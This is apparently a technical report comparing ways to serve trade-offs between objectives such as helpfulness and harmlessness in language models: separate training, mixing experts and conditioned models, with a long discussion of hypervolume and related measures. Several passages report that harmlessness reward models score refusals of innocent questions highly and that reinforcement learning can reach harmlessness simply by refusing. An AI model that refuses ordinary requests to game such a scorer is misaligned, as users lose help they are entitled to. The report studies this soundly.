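# How well mixing language models at inference time covers the trade-offs between objectives, compared with separately trained and conditioned models

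## Conflicting objectives and three ways to serve them

After a language model's initial training on text, developers usually tune it so that its responses have qualities people want, such as helpfulness, harmlessness or brevity. The common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a second network learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to write responses that the second network scores highly. Ordinary RLHF produces one model with a fixed balance among these qualities. But the qualities conflict, and users disagree about how to balance them. A primary school and a toxicology laboratory might both ask for a helpful and harmless assistant, but they would disagree about many borderline requests. Multi-objective alignment therefore tries to offer many balances.

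A developer can train a separate model for every balance between objectives, train one model per objective and mix them when a request arrives, or train one model that takes the balance as an input. Separate training targets each balance directly but requires many training runs. There is some dispute over how much quality the other two methods give up by training fewer models.

### One prompt, two scores

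Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, gave a tuned model the prompt "What are some animals i can hunt for fun?" with different instructions about what to prioritize. When told to prioritize only helpfulness, the model listed deer, ducks, turkeys, elk, moose and bear. When told to prioritize helpfulness and harmlessness equally, it gave a similar list and added advice to check local laws and get the proper licenses. When told to prioritize only harmlessness, it declined to answer.

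Helpfulness and harmlessness are the two objectives here. An objective is a quality of a response that receives its own score, usually from a reward model. This is a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, and it typically learns from human comparisons. If response A scores d points above response B, the predicted chance that a person picks A is 1/(1 + exp(−d)), so a gap of zero means even odds and a gap of 2 means about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the recorded choices. The predictions depend only on score differences between responses to the same prompt, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary.

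In practice, an objective is whatever its reward model rewards. Lee and colleagues found that a widely used harmlessness scorer gave high scores to refusals of innocent questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt. A different harmlessness scorer, which was not used in training, penalized the same refusals.

They also measured how strongly each pair of objectives conflicts. On responses from a model not tuned for either objective, the helpfulness and harmlessness scorers ranked only about 26% of response pairs in the same order, compared with the 50% expected by chance. For humor and helpfulness, the figure was 36 to 38%. For summary quality and faithfulness to the source, it was about 44%, close to chance, and the methods showed little trade-off between the two. How much two objectives conflict thus depends on the scorers and prompts as well as on which objectives are chosen.

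### Domination, the Pareto front and preference weights

Each reward applies to a single response, so researchers evaluate a whole model by averaging each reward over its responses to many test prompts. With two objectives, this gives a pair of scores. One model dominates another if it scores at least as high on every objective and strictly higher on at least one. Suppose four models have these scores for helpfulness and harmlessness: A (2.0, 0.5), B (1.4, 1.4), C (1.0, 1.2) and D (0.3, 1.9). B dominates C, so there is no reason to choose C. None of A, B and D dominates another, so the choice among them depends on how much one values each objective. The Pareto front is the set of attainable score combinations in which no objective can improve without another getting worse.

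Preference weights, written w below, represent the taste as non-negative numbers that sum to one, each giving how much one objective counts. Linear scalarization, which *Preference Orchestrator* (2025) describes as the typical approach, uses these weights to combine several rewards into a weighted sum. With equal weights, B has the highest sum at 1.4, compared with 1.25 for A and 1.1 for D. With a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness, A has the highest sum at 1.7.

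If all the weights are positive, a model that maximizes the weighted sum always lies on the Pareto front, since any model that dominated it would have a higher sum. If a weight is zero, the model may not be on the front, because the ignored objective might be improvable without worsening the others. Points that maximize the sum for some choice of weights are called supported points. A front can also contain points that don't maximize it for any choice of weights, and some researchers reject the weighted sum for other reasons. *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, for instance, maximizes one objective subject to minimum levels on the others. Most of the methods below still aim to maximize the weighted sum.

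### The target for one setting of the weights

For given preference weights, the usual goal is the language model π that maximizes

E[ w₁r₁(x, y) + w₂r₂(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ πref)

where x is a prompt, y is a response that π generates, r₁ and r₂ are the two rewards, and E takes the average over prompts and responses. The reference model πref is the model from which tuning starts. The KL divergence is the average, over responses from π, of the logarithm of π's probability for the response divided by the reference model's. It is zero when the two models agree completely and grows as they drift apart, and the coefficient β sets the price of drifting. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, explain why the penalty matters: reward models are accurate only on text resembling their training data, and without a penalty the tuned model can collapse onto a handful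 of high-scoring answers.

This problem has an exact solution if π may be any probability distribution at all:

π_w(y | x) = πref(y | x) · exp( [w₁r₁(x, y) + w₂r₂(x, y)] / β ) / Z(x)

The probability of each response under π_w is its probability under the reference model, multiplied by exp(weighted reward / β) and divided by the total Z(x) so that the probabilities sum to one. This is the optimum because substituting the formula into the goal gives β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_w) for each prompt. Z(x) does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the goal is highest when π equals π_w and the divergence is zero.

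A toy version of the hunting prompt illustrates the formula. It has only three possible responses, and β is 0.5. The left half of the table gives invented probabilities and rewards, and the last three columns give the optimal model's probabilities.

| Response | Reference probability | Helpfulness reward | Harmlessness reward | All weight on helpfulness | Equal weights | All weight on harmlessness |
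|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain list of animals | 60% | 2.0 | −1.0 | 84% | 40% | 1% |
| List with legal advice | 30% | 1.5 | 0.5 | 16% | 54% | 13% |
| Refusal | 10% | −1.0 | 2.0 | under 0.1% | 7% | 86% |

At equal weights, the plain list and the refusal both have a weighted reward of 0.5, but the list remains six times as likely because it was six times as likely under the reference model. A smaller β would shift nearly all the probability to the list with legal advice. Raising β to 5 would bring the probabilities close to those in the reference column.

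A real language model has too many possible responses for anyone to compute Z(x), so training has to approximate the solution that the formula gives.

### Separately trained models

Multi-objective RLHF approximates the optimum for one setting of the weights w at a time. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure. The developer first trains a reward model for each objective and then fixes w. The language model generates responses, the reward models score them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to raise the weighted reward minus the KL penalty. For each new setting of w, the developer starts again from the reference model and repeats the reinforcement learning.

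Zhou and colleagues proposed multi-objective direct preference optimization (MODPO), which does this without reinforcement learning. It builds on the method of Rafailov and colleagues, who rearranged the closed-form solution to express a reward in terms of the model that is optimal for it. The reward equals β log(π/πref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Because human comparisons involve two responses to the same prompt, the extra term cancels, and a developer can fit the language model directly to the comparisons as though it were the reward model.

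With two objectives, the same rearrangement gives the weighted sum w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ in place of a single reward. Solving for r₁ yields

r₁ = (β/w₁) · log(π/πref) − (w₂/w₁) · r₂ + a term that cancels

MODPO trains on comparisons for objective 1, say helpfulness, and takes r₂ from an existing harmlessness reward model. The r₂ term acts as a margin. When the more helpful response is also safer, the loss raises its probability more than the helpfulness labels alone would require. When the more helpful response is much less safe, the loss raises its probability less, and may even favor the other response. The harmlessness model needs training only once, but each setting of w still needs its own language model.

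Multi-objective RLHF and MODPO have the same optimum in theory, but their results differed when Zhou and colleagues compared them using two existing reward models in place of human judges. MODPO's set of models was at least as good overall. It generally did better on helpfulness, while multi-objective RLHF did slightly better on harmlessness. Zhou and colleagues suggest that multi-objective RLHF may have had this advantage because a model can become harmless simply by refusing, which reinforcement learning can easily discover. The trade-offs that separately trained models achieve therefore depend on the training algorithm as well as the objective.

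The obvious drawback is the number of training runs. With weights in steps of 0.1, two objectives require 11 models, three require 66, and four require 286. A coarser grid needs fewer runs but may serve users whose preferences fall between grid points badly, because a small change in preferences can change the best solution a lot (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023, *Rewarded soups*). The position paper *Pluralistic AI Alignment Requires Inference-Time Multi-Objective Control* treats retraining a large model for each configuration as infeasible.

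### Mixed experts and conditioned models

Mixing cuts the number of training runs to one per objective. The developer tunes one expert model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, then combines them in proportions that follow the user's weights. Rame and colleagues average the experts' parameters (the numbers that training changes) to produce one ordinary model, which requires the experts to share an architecture and a starting point. In *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) instead run the experts side by side and combine their probabilities for each next token (a word or piece of a word). These experts can differ in size but must divide text into tokens in the same way.

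A conditioned model needs one training run, during which the requested balance between objectives varies. Lee and colleagues state the balance at the start of the prompt, such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", and reward each response according to the weights in its prompt. Other conditioned models take target scores instead of weights, or receive the weights through their parameters.

| | Separately trained models | Mixed experts | Conditioned model |
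|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer trains | One model per setting of the weights | One expert per objective | One model, over many settings |
| Models to train, for N settings and M objectives | N | M | 1 |
| What the developer stores | N models | M experts | One model |
| What changes with a request | Which model answers | The mixing proportions | The input to the model |

The counts describe the standard case, but the line between mixing and conditioning is less clear than the table suggests. *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters* (Karouzos and Aletras, 2026) uses a small set of added parameters, called an adapter, for each objective and blends the adapters according to the user's weights. At request time this looks just like parameter mixing. But the method trains the adapters together, in one run, on responses generated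 from blends, so this report classifies the result as a conditioned model.

Quality depends on whether training covers the balances between the extremes. A helpfulness expert and a harmlessness expert are each trained at one extreme, so mixing them at 60/40 has to produce a good model without any training at that balance. A conditioned model is trained at 60/40, but the same parameters have to serve every other balance as well, and rarely sampled balances may get too little training. Training a separate model for each balance avoids both problems, which is the basic reason to expect it to perform best.

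### Why separate training became the standard to match

Training a separate model is the only one of the three methods that devotes a full run to the exact weighted target a user has asked for. If the optimization were perfect, no mixture or conditioned model with the same architecture, reference model and β could beat the separately trained model on that target. Lee and colleagues therefore use separately trained models as a "per-preference oracle", and *Bone Soups* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also refers to an oracle.

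Separately trained models are also a practical baseline, because nobody knows the true Pareto front of a language model. Rame and colleagues observe that better data, a better algorithm or better settings could always raise the scores, so a front only has meaning relative to some training procedure. They therefore compared their mixtures with separately trained models, keeping the rest of the procedure the same.

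Separate training, the oracle, does not always give the best results, though. Xie and colleagues report that merging models trained on blends of rewards gave a better front than separate training on two of three pairs of objectives in a question-answering task. Karouzos and Aletras trained ten specialists on Qwen3.5-9B, using two algorithms and five settings of the objective weights. At equal weights, their single conditioned model beat all ten on both objectives. It scored 5.586 for helpfulness and 8.487 for harmlessness, against 5.040 and 7.747 for the equal-weight specialist from the stronger set. Even the specialists trained only for helpfulness scored lower on helpfulness than the conditioned model, so they had stopped well short of their own optimum, unless the conditioned model had simply drifted further from the reference model.

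Separately trained models are therefore an imperfect baseline, and a method that matches them in one experiment may have matched a weak training run. The comparison also has to cover the whole range of weightings, because a method can do well when the objectives are weighted equally and poorly when one objective gets nearly all the weight. One measure that covers the range is hypervolume, the area of score combinations that a set of models dominates. The question is then how close mixed experts and conditioned models come to separately trained ones, and under what conditions.

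## How two fronts are compared

To trace a method's front, researchers choose a grid of preference weights and generate responses to the same test prompts at each setting. They then average each reward over the responses and plot the averages as one point per setting. With two objectives, the grid often has eleven settings, from all the weight on one objective to all the weight on the other in steps of 0.1.

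For helpfulness and harmlessness, Karouzos and Aletras scored one response to each of 1,354 test prompts at every setting, so a front with eleven settings summarizes nearly 15,000 responses. The grid of settings gets coarser as the number of objectives grows. Lee and colleagues used 13 settings for three objectives, while varying the weights in steps of 0.1 would require 66.

Some published fronts are built differently. *Multi-Objective Alignment of Large Language Models Through Hypervolume Maximization* (Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, 2024) groups 200 prompts into clusters and plots one point per model and cluster. A front through the best points can join one model's scores on easy prompts to another model's scores on hard ones. It doesn't show what a user gets on average at any weighting, so it can't be compared with a front from an eleven-point sweep.

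If one front lies entirely outside another, the plot shows which is better. When fronts cross, as they often do, which one is better depends on the measure used.

### Hypervolume

With two objectives, hypervolume is the area that a front dominates, measured from a reference point worse than the scores of interest. A rectangle extends from the reference point to each point on the front, and the hypervolume is the area that the rectangles cover together, counting overlaps once. With three objectives, the rectangles become boxes and the area becomes a volume. *Multiobjective optimization using evolutionary algorithms* (Zitzler and Thiele, 1998) introduced the measure to compare algorithms that search for solutions by repeatedly varying and selecting candidates. *Multiobjective Evolutionary Algorithms* (Zitzler and Thiele, 1999) used it again under the name "size of the space covered".

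The four invented models from the previous section had helpfulness and harmlessness scores of A (2.0, 0.5), B (1.4, 1.4), C (1.0, 1.2) and D (0.3, 1.9). With (0, 0) as the reference point, the region they cover divides into three vertical strips. D sets the height at 1.9 for helpfulness between 0 and 0.3, B sets it at 1.4 between 0.3 and 1.4, and A sets it at 0.5 between 1.4 and 2.0. C adds no area because its rectangle lies inside B's. The hypervolume is the total area of the strips, 0.3 × 1.9 + 1.1 × 1.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 2.41.

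If every point on one front is dominated by a point on the other, the first front's region fits inside the second's, so its hypervolume can't be larger, whatever the reference point. This guarantee doesn't apply when the fronts cross, and their ranking can then depend on the reference point. Changing the units doesn't affect the ranking, because multiplying all helpfulness scores by ten multiplies every area by ten.

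### The reference point can reverse a ranking

Suppose one method produces a wide front with points (1, 5) and (5, 1), and another a compact front with points (3, 4) and (4, 3). Because each front has only two points, its area is the sum of two rectangles minus their overlap.

| Reference point | Wide front | Compact front |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 5 + 5 − 1 = 9 | 12 + 12 − 9 = 15 |
| (−4, −4) | 45 + 45 − 25 = 65 | 56 + 56 − 49 = 63 |

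The compact front has the larger area when measured from (0, 0), but the wide front has the larger area when measured from (−4, −4), because a more distant reference point gives more weight to the extremes of a front. Moving the reference point from (0, 0) to (−c, −c) adds c² to the area of either front, plus c times the sum of the front's best score on each objective. That sum is 10 for the wide front and 8 for the compact one, so the wide front gains 2 more than the compact front for each unit of c. The wide front's area is 6 smaller at c = 0, equal at c = 3, and larger beyond that.

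A reference point close to the fronts can exclude their extreme points from the hypervolume. From (2, 2), the wide front has a hypervolume of zero, because each of its points falls below 2 on one objective. *APEX* (2026), a paper on image generation, used the untuned model's scores as the reference point. A specialist trained to render legible text raised text accuracy from 0.59 to 0.92, but its scores fell from 4.07 to 4.06 on one measure of image quality and from 5.39 to 5.32 on another, so its hypervolume was zero. Single-objective experts, which supply the ends of a mixed front, are especially prone to this.

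Researchers on evolutionary algorithms usually put the reference point slightly below the nadir point, which combines the worst score on each objective along the Pareto front. Ishibuchi, Imada and colleagues (2017) suggested that this habit had not been examined closely because it seemed to work well. Their later study, *How to Specify a Reference Point in Hypervolume Calculation*, relates the choice of reference point to the arrangement of points that maximizes hypervolume, and proposes a way to choose a reference point for fair comparisons. Ishibuchi (2022) showed in experiments that results change with the reference point, and concluded that a comparison needs several measures.

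Papers on language models have no common rule for choosing the reference point. Karouzos and Aletras place it at −9 on both the helpfulness and the harmlessness reward, and rescale so that a model scoring 9 on both would have a hypervolume of 1. Lee and colleagues take the lowest score on each objective across all methods and settings, then subtract 10% of the range. This rule adapts to the data, but it also makes the result depend on which methods are compared. With only the wide and compact fronts, the reference point is (0.6, 0.6), and the compact front has the larger hypervolume, 10.6 to 3.4. Adding a third method that scores (−3, −3) lowers the reference point to (−3.8, −3.8), and the wide front then has the larger hypervolume, 61.4 to 59.8. Because hypervolume depends on the reference point, values from different papers can't be compared directly.

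Alongside hypervolume, Zitzler and Thiele computed coverage, which avoids this problem because it needs no reference point. Coverage is the share of one front's points that some point on the other front equals or dominates, and it is computed in both directions. For the wide and compact fronts it is zero both ways, which is the right result because neither method is better for everyone. Coverage also avoids another weakness they identified, that hypervolume may overrate points where a front bulges outward. However, it doesn't measure how much better one front is than the other.

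### More settings produce more area

A front's hypervolume also depends on how many points the researcher measured. Suppose that the true front is the straight line x + y = 1 between (0, 1) and (1, 0). The full triangle below it has an area of 0.5, but a finite sweep only covers a staircase inside that triangle. With n evenly spaced points, including both ends, the staircase has an area of

1/2 − 1/(2(n − 1))

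Five points give 0.375 and eleven give 0.45. The second figure is 20% higher, even though the two sweeps describe exactly the same front.

Unequal numbers of points particularly affect comparisons with separately trained models, because each extra point requires another training run. Karouzos and Aletras trained their specialists at five settings, but tested the conditioned models at eleven and one mixing rule at 25 combinations. Having fewer points put the specialists at only a small disadvantage. On Qwen3.5-9B, the more widely spread set of specialists covered only about 0.8 points of helpfulness and 0.7 of harmlessness, while the axes used to calculate hypervolume were 18 points long. If the front between the specialists were straight, going from five settings to eleven would add about 0.0001 to their hypervolume. On a math task with a larger model, where one set of specialists ranged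 much more widely, the same calculation gives about 0.014. Karouzos and Aletras's new method led those specialists by far more in both cases, so the unequal numbers of settings don't explain its advantage. They could explain such an advantage in an experiment with a nearby reference point and a wide front.

A front can also be missing most of its points and lose very little hypervolume. Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, used a toy task in which a submarine looks for treasure, and the more valuable treasures take more steps to reach. The task has ten Pareto-optimal solutions. A learning algorithm that used linear scalarization ended up with only the two at the extremes after being run with eleven settings of the weights. Its hypervolume was still 777.66, or 97% of the 801.84 for the full front. A different algorithm found nine of the ten and scored 801.82. The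 scores were this close because the reference point was set at 50 steps, far more than any solution on the front took. The most valuable treasure therefore covers about 770 by itself, so the eight missing solutions could add very little.

### A model can score well without being steerable

Hypervolume depends only on the points in a front, not on which weights produced each one, so it can't show whether users get the balance they ask for. The table below compares three invented models at three settings. The steered model follows the requested weights, the backwards model does the opposite, and the fixed model behaves the same whatever the weights.

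| | Steered | Backwards | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores with all weight on helpfulness | (5, 1) | (1, 5) | (4, 4) |
| Scores with equal weights | (3.5, 3.5) | (3.5, 3.5) | (4, 4) |
| Scores with all weight on harmlessness | (1, 5) | (5, 1) | (4, 4) |
| Hypervolume from (0, 0) | 15.25 | 15.25 | 16 |
| Preference-weighted score | 4.5 | 1.8 | 4 |
| Worst-served preference | 3.5 | 1 | 4 |
| Span on each objective | 4 | 4 | 0 |
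| Sparsity | 8.5 | 8.5 | undefined |
| Non-dominated points | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Reversals on each objective | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The fixed model has the highest hypervolume because one good compromise covers a large rectangle. Karouzos and Aletras got a similar result from a control version of their model, for which they kept the adapter mixture and the objective weights equal throughout training. When they varied the mixture afterwards, helpfulness changed by only 0.12 points and harmlessness by 0.17, compared with almost 2 points each for the full method. The control still had a hypervolume of 0.82, higher than any competing method on that model and task, and not far below the full method's 0.87.

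The distant reference point again accounts for much of this hypervolume. One setting of the full method scored 5.501 for helpfulness and 8.622 for harmlessness, and the rectangle between it and the reference point has an area of 0.789. The other ten settings together add at most 0.085. When a paper reports only hypervolume, subtracting the largest single rectangle shows how much of the total comes from offering more than one setting.

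The **preference-weighted score** detects the backwards model. It multiplies each mean reward by the weight the user requested, adds the results at each setting, and averages these sums over the grid. Lee and colleagues call this the inner product. Of these measures, it is the closest to the objective of training with linear scalarization, but unlike hypervolume, it depends on the rewards' units. If one reward runs from 0 to 100 and the other from 0 to 1, the first determines nearly all of the score. Karouzos and Aletras rescale the rewards before calculating it. The average can also hide a group of users whom the model serves badly.

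Lee and colleagues therefore also report the **worst-served preference**, the lowest weighted score anywhere on the grid. This measure is flawed because reward models have an arbitrary zero point. Adding 3 to every harmlessness score changes nothing about the responses, but it raises the weighted score wherever harmlessness has some weight and may change which setting looks worst. They also report the difference between the best-served and worst-served settings, but warn that a model can achieve a small difference by ignoring the weights. The fixed model in the table has a difference of zero.

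The gap in weighted score between a mixture and a model trained separately for the same weights measures more directly what mixing loses. Arbitrary constants cancel out in this difference. Lee and colleagues point out that the largest such gap on the grid is a lower bound on how far a model falls short of the true optimum, since the separately trained model may also fall short of it.

**Span** shows how far a user can move each score, and it is the quickest check for a model that ignores its preference input. It doesn't measure quality, so a method can widen its span by getting worse at one end. In one of Karouzos and Aletras's math comparisons, the method with the widest accuracy range had widened it by including lower accuracies, and it had a lower hypervolume than a method with a narrower range. A short span isn't always a defect, because objectives that barely conflict, like the summarization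 pair in the previous section, leave little to trade off.

**Sparsity** is usually the average squared distance between neighboring points on the front, so lower values mean smaller gaps. It shows the gaps that hypervolume missed in the submarine task, where Shah and Jeewa measured 343.8 for the algorithm that found two solutions and 10.0 for the one that found nine. But a front whose points are all close together also has low sparsity. The **number of non-dominated points** counts the settings that give distinct trade-offs no other setting of the same method beats, however small the differences between them.

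**Reversals** are the steps along the grid at which an objective's weight rises but its mean score falls. The count ignores size, so a drop of 0.001 counts as much as a large one. If the weights had no effect on a model and its eleven points differed only by independent random errors, each objective would show five reversals in ten steps on average, and about three of the eleven points would be non-dominated. On Olmo 3 7B, Karouzos and Aletras counted exactly five reversals per objective for three of their four conditioned baselines, so the shapes of those models' fronts are probably little more than noise.

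### What a fair comparison holds equal

Ishibuchi (2024) says that a fair comparison of evolutionary algorithms must address the stopping condition, the population size, the choice of measure and its settings, and the test problems. The counterparts for language models are the training budget, the number of weight settings, the measures and their reference points, and the prompts.

Lee and colleagues gave every method the same 7-billion-parameter base model, adapter settings and training data. Results may still depend on the base model. When they reimplemented an earlier method for training a conditioned model, its front stayed collapsed, although its inventors had reported a wide one using a larger base model and more extensive training. Lee and colleagues attribute the collapse to their own setting and don't count it against the method. Tuning effort also matters, because developers know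 how to tune their own method better than they know how to tune its rivals. For the methods they had to reimplement, Lee and colleagues tried three learning rates and chose among them using prompts kept out of the final test.

The KL penalty is harder to equalize. A model that drifts further from the reference model can get more reward, so a method can appear better only because its penalty was weaker. In the toy hunting example from the previous section, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.25 at equal weights raises the optimal model's weighted reward from 0.77 to 0.88, but also raises its KL divergence from 0.12 to 0.45.

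Using the same β for every method doesn't solve this. Lee and colleagues consider an expert trained on one reward and a single model trained over many weightings of two. Suppose, as the extreme case, that the single model ignores the requested weights. If the training weights average one half, it effectively maximizes

½r₁ + ½r₂ − β · KL

The expert maximizes r₁ − β · KL. Objective 1 therefore pushes the single model away from the reference model only half as hard as it pushes the expert, and matching that push would require half the β. This calculation is exact only for a model that ignores its weights, but it suggests that an equal β can hold back a conditioned model that has only partly learned to follow them. When Lee and colleagues lowered β accordingly, the fronts improved. But they had also raised the limit on total drift, so they couldn't attribute the whole gain to the lower β. It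 is better to report the measured KL divergence alongside the rewards, or to compare methods at equal divergence.

Decoding, the procedure for choosing each token from the model's probabilities, should match too. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, while sampling draws tokens at random according to their probabilities. Training maximizes the weighted reward averaged over sampled responses. Greedy decoding removes the sampling noise, but it can hide small changes in the probabilities. On a rewriting task, Karouzos and Aletras found that five weight settings had identical scores, and suggest that the mixtures had produced the same greedy rewrites. Length limits should also match, since helpfulness scorers may reward detail. Lee and colleagues cut responses off at 128 tokens, while Karouzos and Aletras allowed 1,024 for helpfulness and harmlessness.

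Training runs also differ by chance. Zitzler and Thiele ran every algorithm 30 times, using the same 30 random starting populations for each. Thirty runs are rarely affordable for language models. Lee and colleagues used five random seeds, and the standard deviation of hypervolume reached about 5% of the mean for one mixing method and 11% for one conditioned method. *APEX* reports single runs and describes this as standard practice. With a single run, a lead of a few percent in hypervolume could easily be due to chance.

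Noise also tends to inflate hypervolume, because the measure keeps the points that errors push outward and discards those that errors push inside the front. Mukherjee and colleagues derived a bound on the error from estimating hypervolume with a limited number of examples, for scores between 0 and 1. The bound grows in proportion to the number of objectives and models, and shrinks with the square root of the number of examples. Applied to eleven settings, two objectives and 1,354 prompts, at 95% confidence, it slightly exceeds the largest possible hypervolume, which is 1. The bound is therefore too loose to be useful here, and repeated runs are the only practical way to estimate the error.

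Finally, the scorer should not be a reward model that the methods used in training. Reward models have flaws, such as giving high scores to refusals of innocent questions, and a method that exploits these flaws more thoroughly will appear higher on the plot. Lee and colleagues checked for this by rescoring their existing responses with reward models that no method had used in training. Because the responses stay the same, any change in the ranking must come from the scorers. This check takes little compute, but it can't reveal flaws that the old and new scorers share. For example, two reward models trained on the same human comparisons may both favor refusals.

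## Mixing the parameters of single-objective models

Averaging the experts' parameters gives a single model that runs as fast as one expert. The average of two good networks can be useless, because a network's output depends on its parameters in a highly nonlinear way. But Rame and colleagues showed in 2023 that averaging works for experts tuned from the same starting model, and that the trade-offs came close to those of separately trained models. Later researchers found cases where averaging falls short, and changed how they train the experts to compensate.

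### The Rewarded Soups method

The developer starts with a pretrained model that can already follow instructions. From this one model, the developer runs reinforcement learning once per objective, changing only the reward. With two objectives, this gives two experts with parameters θ₁ and θ₂. The mixed model has the parameters

θ = λ₁θ₁ + λ₂θ₂

where the mixing proportions λ₁ and λ₂ are non-negative and sum to one. The easiest choice is to set them equal to the preference weights, so that a user who puts 60% of the weight on helpfulness gets 60% of the helpfulness expert. The developer can also score a grid of mixtures on validation prompts and keep the one with the highest weighted reward for that user. This search requires generating and scoring responses, but no further training.

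Rewarded Soups is named after model soups, an earlier technique that averages models trained for the same objective with different training settings to get a single, more accurate model. Rewarded Soups instead averages models trained for different objectives.

### Linear mode connectivity

The method relies on a property called linear mode connectivity. As Rame and colleagues define it for rewards, every mixture must score at least as high on each objective as the corresponding average of the experts' scores:

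R_k(λ₁θ₁ + λ₂θ₂) ≥ λ₁R_k(θ₁) + λ₂R_k(θ₂)

Here R_k is the mean score on objective k. If one expert scores 2.0 for helpfulness and 0.5 for harmlessness, and the other scores 0.3 and 1.9, an equal mixture must score at least 1.15 for helpfulness and 1.2 for harmlessness. On a plot of the two scores, the mixtures must lie on or above the straight line between the two experts.

This is an easy standard to meet, because a developer could reach that line without mixing any parameters, by choosing at random which expert answers each request. Linear mode connectivity therefore shows that averaging does no harm, but not that mixtures match separately trained models. For that, Rame and colleagues needed a second, much stronger hypothesis, which is that the mixtures cover the whole Pareto front attainable with the same training procedure.

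Both hypotheses depend on the shared starting point, which keeps the experts' parameters close together. When two sets of parameters are close, averaging them gives nearly the same predictions as running both networks and averaging their outputs. The difference is roughly proportional to the square of the distance between the parameters. Networks trained from scratch end up too far apart for this to hold. Longer tuning might also drive the experts apart, but when Rame and colleagues doubled the number of training passes for news summarization and image captioning, the mixtures still gave good fronts.

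### When averaging is close to optimal

Rame and colleagues also analyzed a simplified case in which each reward is a quadratic function of the parameters, a reasonable approximation when the parameters stay close together. Suppose that each reward falls equally fast in every direction from its own expert:

R_i(θ) = R_i(θ_i) − η_i · ‖θ − θ_i‖²

The number η_i measures how steep the fall is. The weighted reward is then highest at an average of the experts in the ratio w₁η₁ to w₂η₂, so averaging loses nothing. However, the best proportions equal the preference weights only if both rewards are equally steep. If one reward is twice as steep as the other, the steeper reward's expert should make up two thirds of the average for a user with equal weights.

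In a real network, a reward may depend strongly on some parameters and barely on others. The optimum can then need a different proportion for each parameter, while a soup uses one proportion for all. Rame and colleagues bound the resulting loss using M, the largest ratio between the two rewards' steepness for any single parameter. Suppose each expert scores 1 on its own objective and 0 on the other, and the user weights the objectives equally. Either expert alone has a weighted reward of 0.5, and the best average of their parameters has 0.75. The true optimum is at most 0.78 if M is 2 and at most 0.92 if M is 10, and this bound approaches 1 as M grows. Averaging is thus nearly optimal when both rewards respond to the parameters in similar ways, but it could fall far short of the optimum when they don't.

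An example from Xie and colleagues has just two parameters, x and y:

r₁ = −(x − 1)² − (y − 1)²

r₂ = −(x − 3)² − 4(y + 1)²

The experts sit at (1, 1) and (3, −1). With equal preference weights, the optimum is (2, −0.6), where the weighted reward is −2.60. An equal average of the experts gives (2, 0) and a weighted reward of −3.50. The best average, with 29% of the first expert and 71% of the second, reaches −2.86. About 70% of the gap between the equal average and the optimum comes from using the preference weights as mixing proportions, and a search on validation prompts could recover it. The rest comes from using only averages of these two experts, so changing the proportions can't remove it.

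Later comparisons by Xie and colleagues, Shi and colleagues, and Lee and colleagues all set the mixing proportions equal to the preference weights. This can lower a soup's preference-weighted score, because users get the wrong point on its front. It has much less effect on hypervolume, which doesn't depend on which weights produced each point.

### How soups compared with separately trained models

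For their main experiments, Rame and colleagues used LLaMA-7B, a language model from Meta, tuned to follow instructions. The model summarized Reuters news articles and Reddit posts in one sentence. One reward model scored a summary's completeness and another its factual accuracy. On each dataset, they trained one expert on each reward, then compared mixtures of the two experts with a series of models trained on weighted sums of the rewards.

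The two methods produced fronts of similar shape. Rame and colleagues measured the area between each front and an ideal point, so a smaller area is better, unlike with the usual hypervolume.

| Task | Rewarded Soups | Separately trained models |
|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.367 | 0.340 |
| Reddit summaries | 1.176 | 1.186 |
| Image captions | 0.140 | 0.140 |

Separate training did better on news, where the soup's area was 8% larger. The soup's lead on Reddit was under 1%, too small to mean much. Mixing didn't make the summaries less fluent. According to other language models, the mixtures' fluency fell between that of the two experts.

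The captioning experiment used a network that describes photographs, with BLEU1 and ROUGE as rewards. Both compare a caption with human-written ones, but BLEU1 emphasizes precision and ROUGE emphasizes recall. Using the preference weights as mixing proportions was close to the best choice here, so the large error in the two-parameter example isn't inevitable.

Rame and colleagues also tested technical questions, movie reviews and a chat assistant. For these they trained only one model on an equally weighted blend of the rewards, and the soup's front passed through that model's scores. These tests were easy because the reward models all measured whether a response was adequate and differed mainly in their architecture and training. The responses were also short, at 16 to 32 tokens.

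Even the summarization rewards may not have conflicted much, since Lee and colleagues found little trade-off between a similar pair. Rame and colleagues saw signs that averaging works less well when rewards conflict. In captioning, soups clearly beat separate training for BLEU4 and ROUGE, two similar measures, but lost when one of the rewards was METEOR, which conflicted with the others. In image generation, soups beat separate training with two scorers of visual appeal, but did worse when a third reward was inversely correlated with image quality. Rame and colleagues expected this pattern, since opposed rewards should drive the experts further apart and make M larger.

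Later researchers tested soups on objectives that conflict more, especially helpfulness and harmlessness. Xie and colleagues also trained T5-large, a smaller model, to answer questions with factuality, relevance and completeness as rewards. With all three objectives, the separately trained models dominated the soups. With pairs of objectives, the soups had slightly to substantially higher hypervolumes than the separately trained models, such as 0.28 against 0.27 for factuality and relevance. But the hypervolumes for pairs aren't a fair comparison, because the soups had ten or eleven non-dominated points and the separately trained models had only two or three.

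### A case where no average is optimal

In 2024, Shi and colleagues proved that the optimal model for a weighted reward need not be an average of the experts. Their counterexample has three possible responses that are equally likely under the reference model, three rewards that each give 1 to one response and 0 to the other two, and a KL coefficient of 1.

The network has two layers and gives each response a logit. A response's probability is proportional to the exponential of its logit. In the expert for response 1, a signal passes through a connection of strength 1 in each layer, so response 1 has a logit of 1 and the other two responses have logits of 0. The other experts work the same way, each using its own connections.

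Averaging multiplies the first expert's connections by λ₁ in both layers. The signal passes through both layers, so the mixed model's logit for response 1 is λ₁². Likewise, the logits for responses 2 and 3 are λ₂² and λ₃².

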